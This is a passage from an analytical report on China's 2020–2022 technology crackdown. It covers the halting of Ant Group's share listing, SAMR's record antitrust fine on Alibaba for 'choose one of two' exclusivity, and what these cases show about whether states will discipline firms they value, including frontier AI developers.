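# China's 2020–2022 technology crackdown as evidence that a state will discipline its leading firms

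## The companies, the regulators and the question

Between November 2020 and the middle of 2022, the Chinese government acted against many of the country's largest internet companies. It halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, and it fined the online retailer Alibaba and the ride-hailing company Didi. It also required companies that tutor schoolchildren to become non-profit, and cut children's online gaming to about three hours a week. English-language writers usually call the episode the "tech crackdown", though the name is a little narrow. *China's Big Tech crackdown*, a timeline from the news site The China Project, sorts the actions into nine sectors, including e-cigarettes and insurance, and seven official justifications, from data security to the burden on children.

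The crackdown also bears on whether any government will discipline the firms it most depends on. One current version of this question concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. The Chinese case's value as evidence depends on which firms the state targeted, who acted against them, and how long the crackdown lasted.

### Four companies

Alibaba runs online marketplaces, chiefly Taobao and Tmall, where other businesses sell to consumers. Alibaba Group (2020) reported that customers bought goods and services worth RMB7.05 trillion (about US$1 trillion) through its platforms in the year to March 2020. It also reported 780 million consumers in China and revenue of RMB509.7 billion (US$72 billion). Zhao, in *Regulating big tech in China*, puts sales on Alibaba's platform in calendar 2020 at about twice Amazon's.

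Ant Group grew out of Alipay, which Alibaba set up in 2004 so that shoppers could pay online. By 2020 Alipay connected more than a billion users with 80 million shops, according to Kwan's *Tightening Regulation of Private Enterprises in China*. Small loans had by then overtaken payments as Ant's largest line of business, bringing in 39.4% of revenue in the first half of 2020, compared with 35.9% for payments. About 500 million people took out consumer loans through Ant in the year to June 2020, and the outstanding balance stood at RMB1.73 trillion. Ant carried the risk on only about 2% of the small loans it arranged. Partner banks and investors who bought securities backed by the loans supplied the rest of the money.

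Didi, whose app matches passengers with drivers, has dominated Chinese ride-hailing since it bought Uber's local business in 2016. According to listing documents reported by Caixin Global (2021), it had 377 million users and 13 million drivers in China over the year to March 2021. Quartz gives its 2020 revenue as RMB141.7 billion (US$22 billion), twice Uber's, but its Chinese ride-hailing business earned a profit margin of only 3.1%.

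Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, which had 1.225 billion monthly users at the end of 2020, including users of Weixin, the Chinese version. It is also China's largest provider of online games. Tencent (2021) reported revenue of RMB482.1 billion (US$73.9 billion) for 2020. Games made up 29% of revenue in the last quarter, and players under 18 accounted for 6% of its game receipts in China. Tencent also held large stakes in other companies, including 6.8% of Didi just before Didi listed.

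Alibaba, Tencent, Ant and Didi are all platform firms, companies that run an online marketplace or a service linking users, sellers or drivers. Zhao puts the combined stock-market value of the five largest Chinese internet firms in 2021 at US$1.87 trillion, or about 10.5% of China's GDP. The five include Alibaba and Tencent but not Ant or Didi. The percentage compares market value with a year's output, so it indicates the firms' size but does not measure their contribution to the economy.

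### Party, ministries and regulators

China is a party-state, in which the Communist Party directs the ministries, the regulators and the courts. Party rank takes precedence over government rank in every institution and at every level (Congressional Research Service, *China Primer*, 2024). The Politburo, a body of about 25 officials under Xi Jinping, makes the highest policy decisions. The State Council, China's cabinet, sits below it and runs the ministries and the central bank. Most heads of those agencies are full members of the Party's Central Committee (Lawrence, later edition of the *China Primer*). A Party commission oversees the Supreme People's Court, the prosecutors and the police (Congressional Research Service). Shortly before the crackdown, Xi's 2018 reorganisation strengthened the Party at the expense of the state (Lawrence, *China’s Political System in Charts*, 2021). A firm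 therefore cannot challenge a regulator's decision in a court independent of the Party.

The People's Bank of China (PBoC), the central bank, led the restructuring of Ant. It sets monetary policy and shares financial supervision with two commissions, one for banking and insurance and one for securities. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) is the competition authority, and its other duties include food safety and intellectual property. It can fine a firm up to 10% of a year's revenue for abusing a dominant position.

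The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most unusual of these regulators. It grew out of the Party's propaganda system as a regulator of online content. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended its remit to network security, data and personal information, and it now regulates AI services. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), it sits under the Party's Central Committee rather than the State Council, and it publishes neither its internal structure nor its budget. It houses the secretariat of a commission on cybersecurity that Xi chairs. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told The Diplomat that this gives the agency "a direct line to the top leadership" (*In a League of Its Own*, 2023).

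Much of what these agencies did involved no court or formal charge. In a regulatory interview, officials summon a firm's leaders and tell them what to change. A period of rectification often follows, in which the firm alters its business under supervision until the regulator declares the work finished. Officials can also interview a whole industry at once. *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown* (Lilian Zhang, 2023), published in the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*, reports that the authorities summoned 27 internet companies together in November 2020.

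### Timeline, October 2020 to July 2022

Most of the dates below come from Kwan. The dates of the antitrust investigations come from Zhao, and those of the CAC's actions in July 2021 come from DigiChina. Axios' *How we got here* is the source for the last days before Ant's planned listing, and Reuters' *China takes steps to ease up on regulatory crackdown as economy slows* (2022) is the source for the events of 2022.

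| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | Jack Ma, founder of Alibaba and Ant, criticises financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai (Axios gives 25 October) |
| 2 November 2020 | Four financial regulators, the PBoC among them, summon Ma and Ant's executives |
| 3 November 2020 | The Shanghai exchange suspends Ant's listing, due on 5 November, and Ant withdraws in Hong Kong |
| 24 December 2020 | SAMR opens an antitrust investigation of Alibaba |
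| 26 December 2020 | The PBoC and other regulators order Ant to restructure |
| 7 February 2021 | SAMR issues antitrust guidelines for platform firms |
| 10 April 2021 | SAMR fines Alibaba RMB18.2 billion (about US$2.8 billion) |
| 26 April 2021 | SAMR opens an investigation of the food-delivery company Meituan |
| 30 June 2021 | Didi lists in New York and raises US$4.4 billion |
| 2 July 2021 | The CAC begins a cybersecurity review of Didi and stops it registering new users |
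| 10 July 2021 | The CAC proposes security reviews before foreign listings by data-rich firms |
| 24 July 2021 | Party and cabinet offices order school-tutoring companies to become non-profit |
| 30 August 2021 | The press and publication regulator limits minors to one hour of online gaming on Fridays, weekends and holidays |
| 8 October 2021 | SAMR fines Meituan RMB3.44 billion (US$533 million) |
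| 16 March 2022 | Vice-Premier Liu He, who runs economic policy, signals an easing |
| 21 July 2022 | The CAC fines Didi US$1.2 billion |

Two of these actions show how widely the measures varied in severity. SAMR found that since 2018 Meituan had forced restaurants and other merchants to sign exclusive agreements that kept them off rival apps. Xinhua's *Chinese internet giant Meituan fined over 3.4b yuan for monopoly conduct* (2021) put the fine at about 3% of the company's domestic sales and reported an order to "comprehensively rectify" its operations. Caixin Global's *China Fines Meituan $533 Million to End Antitrust Probe* (2021) called the penalty relatively lenient and noted that the decision removed an uncertainty that had weighed on the shares. Alibaba had paid 4% for the same kind of exclusive dealing. Xie's *A First Look at the RMB 18.2 Billion Anti-Monopoly Penalty Decision* describes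 that fine as the largest in Chinese antitrust enforcement. In both cases SAMR acted against a contract practice and left the company in business.

The tutoring order went much further and came from higher up, issued jointly by the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council. Companies that taught children of primary and junior-high age outside school hours had to register as non-profit institutions and could no longer raise money by listing shares. This ended their business model, and shares in New Oriental, one of the large tutoring companies, fell steeply. The industry had few defenders in government. Bloomberg's *Why China Is Cracking Down on Its Technology Giants* describes tutoring firms as profiting from the intense competition for places at top universities, and Kwan counts the cost of education among the burdens on families that the leadership wanted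 to reduce. The harshest measure of the campaign may therefore be weak evidence of how a government treats companies it prizes.

### The reluctance claim

A national champion is a domestic firm whose success the government treats as an economic or strategic asset. According to the reluctance claim, governments avoid acting against such firms because they depend on them for growth, revenue and prestige. This can happen without corruption, because a minister who restrains a champion gives up a visible benefit now, such as investment or a lead over a foreign rival, to avoid a harm that may never come.

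For most of two decades China fitted this description well. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2022), in *Agility Over Stability*, writes that the "Great Firewall", the state's system for blocking foreign websites, shielded Alibaba, Tencent and others from foreign competition while they grew. While the leadership was promoting innovation and entrepreneurship, she argues, regulators avoided enforcement that might threaten the sector's growth. Zhao likewise finds no major antitrust case against the big platforms until 2021. The crackdown reversed this approach, so China's earlier record supports the claim that the crackdown is cited against.

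The reversal was abrupt. Ivan Platonov, an analyst at the research firm EqualOcean, told Fortune (2021) that the halting of Ant's listing warned other Chinese companies that they needed to please Beijing before raising public capital. The argument is that a government able to do this to the largest share offering in history can do it to any domestic firm, however successful. American and European authorities were also pursuing large technology firms in those years, which Zhang gives as a reason for caution about treating China as a special case. In her view, China differs much more in how it regulates these firms, with few institutional constraints on administrative power, than in why it does so.

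The crackdown on shopping and taxi companies is more relevant to AI than it was in 2020, because some of the same companies now build AI. Shi (2026) reports that Ant spent RMB35 billion on AI research and development in 2025, up from RMB23.5 billion the year before. But an AI developer may matter to a state in ways that a lender or a game publisher does not. One case of discipline also refutes only the crudest version of the reluctance claim, that governments never act. The more plausible version is that they act rarely, briefly, and when they have little to lose. Four questions help to judge the Chinese cases against this version.

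1. Was the target valued by the state?
2. Did the state knowingly bear a cost?
3. Did the firm's conduct change?
4. Did the resolve last?

The crackdown is evidence that a state will discipline its leading firms only if the government valued those firms when it punished them. Ant looks like a strong case, because its listing was to be a landmark for the Shanghai exchange's new technology board, which had opened the year before at Xi's own request. But if the leadership had already decided that consumer apps mattered less than, say, semiconductors, the crackdown shows a change in priorities rather than a willingness to discipline a firm it still valued.

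To meet the test of cost, the crackdown must have hurt the state itself, through lost growth, jobs, investment or standing. A falling share price hurts shareholders first, and many of them may live abroad. Just before Didi's listing, SoftBank's Vision Fund held 21.5% of the company and Uber 12.8%. Officials must also have expected the losses, because a government that the markets took by surprise has not shown that it was willing to accept them. The Ant decision is again the most promising evidence, because whoever cancelled an offering of US$34 billion or more must have known what they were giving up.

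Changes in a company's conduct are harder to observe than a fine. Alibaba's fine was about an eighth of the net income it reported for the year to March 2020, and a company can pay that much without changing how it operates. Whether the state disciplined these firms depends on whether merchants could afterwards sell on rival platforms, whether Ant put more of its own capital behind its loans, and whether Didi handled its data differently.

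Liu He signalled an easing sixteen months after Ant's listing was halted, but fines continued. Lilian Zhang reports that observers took a penalty of nearly US$1 billion against Ant in July 2023 as the end of the campaign. Regulators may have stopped because the firms had complied or, as Reuters suggested at the time, because the economy was slowing. If the economy was the reason, the state's reluctance to discipline its leading firms was only delayed. The difference matters to any firm deciding whether to change its business or wait.

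## Halting Ant Group's share listing

### Approvals, pricing and the speech

Ant planned to sell about US$34.5 billion of shares, split between Hong Kong and the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. A STAR listing needs approval from the exchange and then from the securities regulator, which has 20 working days to register the offering or refuse it. Ant had both approvals by late October 2020. The application went through in about a month, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Kanebridge News republished. The newspaper's sources, who were officials and advisers, partly credited the shareholders Jack Ma had brought in, including the national pension fund, the sovereign wealth fund and the largest state insurers.

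Investors ordered about US$2.8 trillion of the Shanghai shares alone, according to Chen and Frost (2020), *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group*. The offer price valued Ant at about US$315 billion, which was more than 31 times the company's forecast profit for 2021, according to Reuters' *Investors value China's Ant Group at over $200 billion after IPO halt*. That multiple is typical of a technology company and far higher than investors pay for a bank.

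Ma spoke at the Bund Finance Summit in Shanghai on 24 October, the day after Ant settled the price. In the translation published by the blog Interconnected, he called the Basel Accords, the international agreements on how much capital banks must hold, a "seniors club" that treated the ailments of old financial systems. He argued that China's risk was that it barely had a financial system. He complained that regulators kept their own departments free of risk and left the economy to carry it. He said banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral, and he wanted to replace it with credit scoring based on big data, a service Ant sold. Ma also quoted Xi Jinping twice in support of his case, with senior financial regulators in the audience.

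Two people close to Ma told Reuters that associates had urged him to soften the speech and that he had refused. The public response was warm at first. Mowbray (2020), in *Trending in China*, described social media users applauding the speech two days later.

### From 31 October to 3 November

The official reply began on 31 October, when Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the Financial Stability and Development Committee, the State Council body that coordinates financial regulators. Officials there called for innovation with proper supervision, which many observers took as an answer to Ma, according to Caixin Global's *Ahead of Ant Group's Record IPO, China Tightens Online Microlending Rules* (2020).

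On Monday 2 November the PBoC and three other agencies held a regulatory interview with Ant's chairman Eric Jing, its chief executive Simon Hu, and Ma. The securities regulator's brief notice did not describe the discussion. Ant promised to carry out the "views" expressed at the meeting, as South China Morning Post's *Ant Group affirms pledge to embrace supervision, stable innovation in regulatory meeting* (2020) reported. The same day the PBoC and the banking regulator published draft rules for online microlenders, which make small unsecured loans and are not allowed to take deposits. Accounts differ on whether the interview or the draft came first.

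The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on Tuesday 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, and Ant then froze the Hong Kong sale. The company seems to have had no warning. Fortune (2020), citing Bloomberg, reported that Ant was still confirming guests for its listing party in Hong Kong a few hours before the suspension.

### The legal ground

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites two facts in its single operative paragraph: regulators had interviewed Ant's controller and two top executives, and Ant had reported a change in the regulatory environment for financial technology. As a result, the exchange wrote, Ant "may no longer meet the conditions" for listing or the requirements for disclosure. The exchange did not specify which condition was in doubt, allege misconduct, or set a date for reconsidering the matter.

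The exchange cited Article 60 of its own review rules and Article 26 of the STAR Market registration measures, the China Securities Regulatory Commission's *科创板首次公开发行股票注册管理办法（试行）* (2019). Article 26 requires a company to report any major event that occurs between registration and the first day of trading. The exchange must deal with the event promptly and inform the securities regulator if it affects the listing conditions. The express power to suspend an offering belongs to the regulator under the next article, which the exchange did not cite.

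Article 12 contains the condition that best fits the exchange's wording. It bars a company from listing if its business environment has changed, or is about to change, in a way that seriously harms its ability to keep operating. The microlending rules were only a draft, open for public comment until 2 December, so they would count as a change that was about to happen. On that reading, the suspension had a basis in law, but officials can also disqualify almost any company in a regulated industry by proposing a new rule for it.

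The case for delaying the listing was reasonable. Investors had agreed on a price before the draft rules appeared, and the securities regulator later said the rules could have a major effect on Ant's structure and profits. Iris Tan, an analyst at Morningstar, told Caixin Global that the suspension gave Ant time to disclose those effects. That would explain a delay of some months, but Ant still has not listed six years later.

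### Ant's lending and the capital rule

Ant lent through two products inside the Alipay app. Huabei worked like a credit card for everyday purchases, and Jiebei offered larger short-term loans. Ant used the payment and spending records it already held to assess applicants, and earned income on each transaction. About 100 partner banks supplied most of the money, and Ant freed cash for new lending by selling loans as securities.

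Under the draft rules, an online microlender would have to fund at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. To raise that money, it could borrow no more than its net assets from banks and shareholders, and no more than four times its net assets through bonds and securitised loans. BloombergQuint's *Why China Changed the Rules on Jack Ma's Ant Group* gives the research firm Bernstein's estimate of what this meant for Ant.

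| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit enabled, June 2020 | | RMB1.73 trillion |
| Part on Ant's own books | 2% of RMB1.73 trillion | about RMB35 billion |
| Part Ant would have to fund | 30% of RMB1.73 trillion | about RMB520 billion |
| Limit on borrowing | 1 + 4 | 5 times net assets |
| Net assets needed | RMB520 billion ÷ 5 | RMB104 billion |
| Net assets held | | about RMB35 billion |
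| Shortfall | RMB104 billion − RMB35 billion | about RMB69 billion |

The two RMB35 billion figures, one for a stock of loans and the other for the lenders' capital, match by coincidence. The estimate is on the high side because it counts the whole balance as joint lending and caps loans at five times net assets. A lender that borrows five times its net assets can lend those assets too, for a total of six times net assets. Dividing by six lowers the requirement to about RMB87 billion, still two and a half times what Ant held.

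Ant could have covered the shortfall, since the share sale would have raised more than three times that amount, roughly RMB230 billion at that week's exchange rate, and the draft allowed three years for the transition. The rule mainly hurt Ant's valuation. Ant had grown quickly because each new loan tied up little of its own capital, and the draft required it to fund fifteen times as large a share of each loan. Analysts expected investors to value Ant more like a bank if it listed later.

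Other clauses barred any shareholder from controlling more than one microlender operating nationally, and Ant owned two. Lenders also had to run their own credit checks. A source close to one regulator told Caixin Global that this might force Huabei and Jiebei out of the Alipay system.

The binding rules kept the 30% share. According to The Japan Times, the banking regulator applied it to every loan made jointly by a platform and a bank from 1 January 2022. It also capped a bank's joint lending with any one platform at 25% of the bank's core capital.

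### Why the listing stopped

Concern about financial risk is the best-documented explanation for the halt, and much of the evidence predates the speech. Regulators had been considering microlending rules for at least a year, and in September 2020 they capped the use of securitised loans to fund consumer credit. A further rule, in force from 1 November, required companies with businesses in several parts of finance to obtain a licence and hold more capital. Caixin Global's *Stricter Regulations Challenge Ant Group and Fintech's Rapid Rise* (2020) attributes much of Ant's growth to regulatory arbitrage, meaning that Ant did the work of a bank without meeting the requirements for banks. The concern was reasonable, because a company that chooses the borrowers but bears only 2% of the losses has a weak incentive to choose carefully.

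Risk does not explain the timing, though, since the authorities had approved the listing only weeks before. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* asks why regulators who were already drafting the rules waited until the last moment. Reuters' sources gave a partial answer, saying that the scale of Ant's lending, disclosed in its filings from late August, had surprised the regulators. But the regulators still had about two months to act after those disclosures began.

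The speech explains the date better, but the evidence for it is weaker. Zhai, Zhu and Leng (2020) interviewed a dozen officials, executives and investors, all anonymous, for the Reuters article *How billionaire Jack Ma fell to earth and took Ant's mega IPO*, and half called the speech the trigger for a major escalation. In their account, furious regulators began compiling reports on Ant, including one on how Huabei encouraged poor and young people into debt. The State Council's general office sent senior leaders, including Xi, a report on public reaction to the speech. Some of the reports described that reaction as negative, which is hard to reconcile with the applause Mowbray found online. Liu He and others then sent written instructions, and officials rushed out the draft rules.

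Regulators were already considering the 30% share before that week. Lufax, another online finance company, had told investors during its own October share sale that regulators wanted large microlenders to fund 20–30% of joint loans. Two of the Reuters sources said that Ant also knew the details weeks ahead, which Ant denied. Most likely, the rule was coming anyway and the speech brought it forward, which halted the listing.

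The same sources said regulators had previously left Ma mostly alone, partly because of his ties to senior officials and partly out of national pride in his success. They said that about five years earlier the PBoC had dropped a plan to regulate Ant's payment and wealth-management business after Ma lobbied the central government. Ant disputed that Ma had bypassed the regulators. If the sources' account is right, Ant had the protection that the reluctance claim predicts and lost it within ten days.

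A third explanation appeared in February 2021, in the *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Kanebridge News. More than a dozen officials and advisers said a government inquiry begun before the speech had found politically connected investors behind layers of holding companies. One was Boyu Capital, a private-equity firm co-founded by a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin. Commercial records seen by the newspaper traced Boyu's money through a Shanghai subsidiary and two other firms to a stake of nearly 1%, worth close to US$3 billion at the offer price. Ant's prospectus listed the last firm in the chain but did not mention Boyu. Ant replied that it had fully disclosed its shareholding structure.

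The records indicate that the stake existed, but only the anonymous officials connect it to the decision. Euromoney wrote that their story felt "like spin" from people who wanted to present their work as serving Xi's aims. One on-the-record remark gives the story some support. On the day of Ma's speech, Pan Gongsheng, a deputy governor of the PBoC, told a forum in Beijing that some non-financial companies with complex shareholding structures had expanded blindly into finance. People close to the bank said he meant Ant.

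Whatever the motive, halting the listing also hurt the state. Its pension fund and sovereign wealth fund had stood to profit alongside Boyu, and the STAR Market lost its largest offering.

The best-known claim about the case, that Xi personally stopped the sale, comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of 12 November 2020, relayed by Malay Mail (2020), that cited Chinese officials with knowledge of the matter. Na adds in *Even the Supreme Leader Feels Displeased with Ma Yun* that it was unclear who first proposed the halt. In its decision, the exchange presented the suspension as its own. The nearest official evidence is from late December, when Pan told reporters that regulators were acting on the priorities of the Party's Central Committee and of recent Politburo and economic meetings (People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*).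 His statement establishes that the leadership backed Ant's restructuring. It is plausible that Xi personally ordered the halt in November, given how power works in a party-state, but the claim rests on anonymous sources.

### Rectification and the 2023 fine

Pan was describing a second interview, on 26 December 2020. He faulted Ant for poor corporate governance, contempt for compliance rules, excluding rivals and harming consumers (Chongqing Daily, 2020). Regulators told Ant to return to its origins in payments, obtain a licence for its credit-scoring work and set up a financial holding company under their supervision. A third interview followed in April 2021, by which time Ant had drawn up a rectification plan under the regulators' guidance. China Daily's *金融管理部门再次联合约谈蚂蚁集团 “约谈”用英语怎么说?* (2021) describes a company's actions after such an interview as "voluntary", but Ant had little room to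 refuse because its listing was frozen and its main source of revenue was under review.

The plan required Ant to disconnect Alipay from Huabei and Jiebei, give up its monopoly on the information it collected and reduce the risk of a rush of withdrawals from its investment funds, according to Fan (2023), in *Regulators fine Ant Group 7.12b yuan for violations*. In December 2022 the authorities let Ant's consumer finance company raise RMB10.5 billion, which put more capital behind the loans.

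Ma lost control of Ant in January 2023, when the company rearranged its main shareholders' voting rights so that nobody, alone or jointly with others, could control it. Ant presented this as better corporate governance, while analysts told Hong Kong Free Press that it might have helped bring Ant back into favour. The change also delayed any STAR listing, because the 2019 measures exclude companies whose controller has changed in the past two years.

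On 7 July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its affiliates RMB7.123 billion (US$984 million), including confiscated income, for violations in areas including corporate governance, consumer protection, anti-money-laundering controls and fund sales. They announced at the same time that Ant and its peers had corrected most of their outstanding problems and that "normalised supervision" would replace the special campaign. Ant said it had completed its rectification. Both sides had an interest in closing the matter, so these statements are weaker evidence of changed conduct than the lending rule and the separation of the apps.

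Ant's value fell by more than 200 times the fine. Caijing's *蚂蚁分拆融资启幕* (2026) values the company at RMB2.1 trillion just before the planned listing and RMB567.1 billion in 2023. New lending rules and a weaker market for technology shares account for some of the fall.

Ant is profitable in 2026 and still private. It earned about RMB15.2 billion in the first half of the year, up about 17%, according to an estimate based on Alibaba's accounts in Sina Finance's *蚂蚁集团上半年利润增长17%，将持续投入AI* (2026). In December 2024 Ma, who had largely withdrawn from public life, urged staff towards AI at the company's twentieth anniversary (Chen, 2024, *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown*). Ant said that month it had no plan to list.

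Ant Group's subsidiaries are raising money instead. Xinhua's *Ant International raises 1.2 bln USD for global expansion* (2026) reports that Ant International, the overseas payments business based in Singapore, raised about US$1.2 billion in July 2026, partly from Ant and Alibaba. OceanBase, a database company, is close to completing a round of more than RMB4 billion. Caixin's *蚂蚁旗下数据库OceanBase首轮融资超40亿元 投后估值超240亿元* (2026) names two Beijing government-backed industry funds among the investors, so part of the state is buying into a subsidiary of the group whose share sale the state stopped. The article also reports that OceanBase's chief executive considers the company ready for a listing.

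### The limits of refusing a listing

Refusing a listing hurts a company's owners before it hurts the company. Ant had raised US$14 billion from private investors in 2018, and after the suspension Reuters found it unclear how the foreign investors would cash out. Ant continued lending and processing payments. It was profitable and had shareholders willing to invest more, so losing US$34.5 billion in new capital slowed its plans without threatening its survival. A company that spends more cash than it brings in and has run out of private backers would be much worse off.

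The 30% rule and the rectification plan, not the suspension, changed the terms of Ant's loans, and regulators could have imposed both on a listed Ant. The suspension gave regulators time to write the rules before public shareholders had money at stake. It also gave Ant's owners a reason to cooperate for as long as they hoped to try again to list the company. Regulators can withhold a listing only before the shares start trading, and any later action that damages the company hurts the public investors who bought them.

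A company that can fund its growth from profits or private investment can therefore go without a listing and continue the activity that worried regulators. To change the company's conduct, a government needs authority over the activity itself, such as control over the licences and funding rules that Ant could not do without. China's regulators had that authority over lending well before 2020, and the size of Ant's loan business shows how long they had left it largely unused.

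## Fining and supervising Alibaba

The Anti-Monopoly Law already gave SAMR the power to stop the practice for which it punished Alibaba. The law forbids a dominant company from making its trading partners deal only with it, unless it has a justifiable reason. SAMR therefore only had to apply an existing law to the country's largest online retailer, whereas the financial regulators had needed a new rule and a pending share listing to act against Ant.

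### "Choose one of two"

The practice's Chinese name, *er xuan yi*, means "choose one of two". A brand that wanted to sell through Alibaba had to stay off rival marketplaces. According to SAMR's penalty decision, Alibaba had made this demand since 2015. The company sorted merchants into seven tiers by sales growth, brand strength and other factors, and concentrated on the top three, its "key accounts". Well-known brands attract shoppers, who in turn attract more merchants, so a rival without those brands finds it hard to grow.

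Some contracts barred a merchant from opening a shop on a competing site, or required it to treat Alibaba as its only online sales channel in China. More often, Alibaba's staff demanded exclusivity orally while negotiating a contract or a promotion. They told merchants to downgrade their flagship stores on rival sites, empty those stores' catalogues, stop dispatching orders from them or keep little stock in them. Alibaba also told merchants to stay out of rivals' annual sales on 18 June and 11 November (Singles' Day), when the platforms compete hardest. Sometimes staff did this just by sending a merchant screenshots of a rival's sale page.

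Alibaba checked compliance by hand and with monitoring software. It gave more traffic to merchants that complied and punished the others. It could take away a merchant's priority position on the sale page, or put the merchant on a "grey list" that barred it from major sales until it dropped the rival platform and passed a check. Alibaba also pushed some merchants' goods down the search results, which SAMR described as a severe punishment because merchants depend on search for their sales. Merchants that still refused lost their key-account status or their contract. SAMR found that most merchants on the grey list complied.

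In June 2019 the appliance maker Galanz publicly accused Tmall of removing its products from search results after Galanz refused to take down its listings on Pinduoduo, a discount marketplace (TechNode, 2021). That October Alibaba's head of public relations called forced exclusivity "a non-issue". In November, at a forum in Alibaba's home city of Hangzhou, SAMR reminded more than 20 e-commerce companies that the practice was illegal.

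SAMR then waited another 13 months before it opened a case. It said the investigation was based on complaints, but Galanz had complained a year and a half earlier. The leadership's priorities had changed more recently. On 11 December 2020, Xie notes, the Politburo called for stronger anti-monopoly work and for preventing the "unregulated expansion of capital". SAMR announced its investigation 13 days later. China's competition authorities had thus gone about five years without bringing an antitrust case against Alibaba over the practice, which fits the reluctance claim.

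### How SAMR found dominance

The ban on exclusive dealing applies only to dominant companies, so SAMR first had to define the market that Alibaba might dominate. It chose online retail platform services in China and excluded physical shops because they serve only nearby customers during opening hours, carry a smaller range, and cannot match goods to buyers with data on their past purchases. Xie points out that the choice mattered because platform firms had often counted offline traders as competitors, which made their market shares look small.

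Alibaba asked SAMR to define the market more narrowly, counting only sales by businesses and not those between individuals, although companies accused of dominance usually want a broader definition. Alibaba may have expected a lower share of the narrower market because its Taobao site was a leading place for individuals and small traders to sell. SAMR replied that platforms provide much the same services to both kinds of seller and can switch from serving one to serving the other by changing their rules.

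SAMR then measured Alibaba's market share both by the platforms' revenue from services and by the value of goods sold. It also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a market with a single seller.

| Year | Alibaba's share of revenue at ten main platforms | Alibaba's share of the value of goods sold online | Concentration index |
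|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 86.07% | 76.21% | 7,408 |
| 2016 | 75.77% | 69.96% | 6,008 |
| 2017 | 78.51% | 63.58% | 6,375 |
| 2018 | 75.44% | 61.70% | 5,925 |
| 2019 | 71.17% | 61.83% | 5,350 |

Chinese law allows the regulator, SAMR, to presume dominance once a company holds half the market, as CMS's *SAMR Imposed Record Fine on Alibaba for Abuse of Dominant Position* (2021) explains. Beyond market share, SAMR cited evidence that Alibaba set its fees in standard contracts that merchants could barely negotiate, controlled which goods shoppers saw, and kept 98% of its customers from one year to the next. SAMR also counted Alibaba's cloud computing and artificial intelligence among the resources that strengthened its market power.

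Alibaba objected that new competitors kept entering and that merchants had more and more places to sell. SAMR's figures give this some support. *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, in the newsletter Pekingnology, points out that the shares and the index were generally falling, even though SAMR called Alibaba's position fairly stable. Still, a share of 62% is well above the threshold.

Finally, Alibaba argued that merchants had signed willingly in return for extra support, and that it punished only those who broke the agreement, to protect its investment in them. SAMR answered that the punishments proved the merchants had not been willing. That argument is weak, because people also face penalties for breaking contracts they freely signed. SAMR argued more convincingly that some merchants had received nothing in exchange for obeying an oral demand, and that Alibaba's spending on traffic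 and promotions served the whole platform, so it did not need exclusivity to recover an investment in any one seller.

### From investigation to decision in 107 days

SAMR announced the investigation on 24 December 2020. Its officials inspected Alibaba's premises, questioned staff, and took evidence from rival platforms and merchants. They relied on material that included contracts, emails, and messages from Alibaba's internal chat service, DingTalk.

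On 6 April 2021 SAMR notified Alibaba of the charges, the proposed penalty, and its rights to respond and request a hearing. Alibaba waived those rights, and SAMR published its decision on 10 April, 107 days after announcing the investigation. The authorities' previous record case, against the American chipmaker Qualcomm, had taken 15 months, according to Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* (2021).

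Alibaba could still have asked SAMR to reconsider or sued in a People's Court, but it did neither. Neither step would have suspended the penalty. In *A Letter to Our Customers and to the Community*, published the same day, the company accepted the penalty "with sincerity" and said it would not have grown without "sound government regulation and service". Two days later its executive vice-chairman, Joe Tsai, told investors that it would not appeal.

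The waiver and the decision not to appeal saved months, but they also meant that no court examined SAMR's evidence, so the scale of the practice remains uncertain. SAMR wrote of "some" merchants and published no count of those who signed exclusive contracts or were punished. Alibaba's chief executive, Daniel Zhang, said on the same investor call, according to a transcript, that the arrangements covered only a few flagship stores on Tmall. SAMR's account of seven tiers, monitoring software and a grey list suggests a bigger operation, because a company would be unlikely to build such a system for a few stores.

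### The size of the fine

SAMR set Alibaba's fine at 4% of its domestic sales in 2019, the year before the investigation began. The law allowed a fine of 1% to 10% of those sales.

| Rate | Calculation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | 1% of RMB455.712 billion | RMB4.557 billion |
| Rate SAMR chose | 4% of RMB455.712 billion | RMB18.228 billion (US$2.78 billion) |
| Rate in the Qualcomm case | 8% of RMB455.712 billion | RMB36.457 billion |
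| Legal maximum | 10% of RMB455.712 billion | RMB45.571 billion |

The fine was nearly three times Qualcomm's in yuan, but half as large relative to sales. Slaughter and May also compare it with the 7% that the packaging company Tetra Pak paid, and suggest that Alibaba's cooperation earned it a lower rate. SAMR wrote that it had considered Alibaba's self-examination and its early end to the conduct, as well as the nature, severity and duration of the offence, but it did not explain how it got from those factors to 4%. The law also allowed SAMR to confiscate illegal gains, which it did not do. Mondaq notes that the authorities often leave these out because they are too difficult to calculate.

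Tsai said the penalty was less than 20% of Alibaba's free cash flow for the past year (the money left after running costs and investment), and that the company held about US$70 billion in cash and short-term investments. SAMR had decided only four cases of abuse of dominance by digital platforms by the end of 2024, including Alibaba's, according to ProMarket. Its antitrust fines in the sector came to just over RMB22 billion, almost all of it from Alibaba and Meituan.

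### The guidance letter and three years of reports

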